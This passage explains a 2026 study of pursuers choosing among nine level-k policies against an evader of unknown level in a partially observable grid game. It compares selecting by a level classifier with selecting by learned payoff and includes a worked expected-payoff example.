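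*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in a pursuit game. Two pursuers, one flying and one on the ground, try to catch an evader on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles that block their view. The evader's level, from 0 to 8, is drawn at the start and stays fixed. The pursuers have nine trained policies, each an approximate best response to one level, and can switch between them at every step.

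The researchers compared two ways of choosing a policy. One trains a classifier to identify the evader's level and then uses the policy trained against that level. The other learns directly which policy leads to the highest discounted payoff. The second method earned 11.2 per cent more than a classifier trained on matches played under its own choices, and 19.8 per cent more than a classifier trained on matches between fixed pairs of policies.

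This is partly because the best response to the most likely type may do badly against the other types. Suppose three types have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A policy that earns 1 against the first type and nothing against the others has an expected payoff of 0.4, but one that earns nothing against the first and 0.8 against each of the others has an expected payoff of 0.48. The best response to the whole mix may also not be a best response to any single level, in which case it isn't among the nine.

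In a further test, the pursuers learned the evader's true level partway through a match, after following other policies, and used the matching policy from then on. The later they learned the level, the worse they did. After a long enough delay, they did worse than the method that chose by payoff, which never learned the level and often used a policy trained against a different one. A policy can be a best response from the start of a match without being optimal in positions it would never have reached on its own, and switching between policies leads to such positions.
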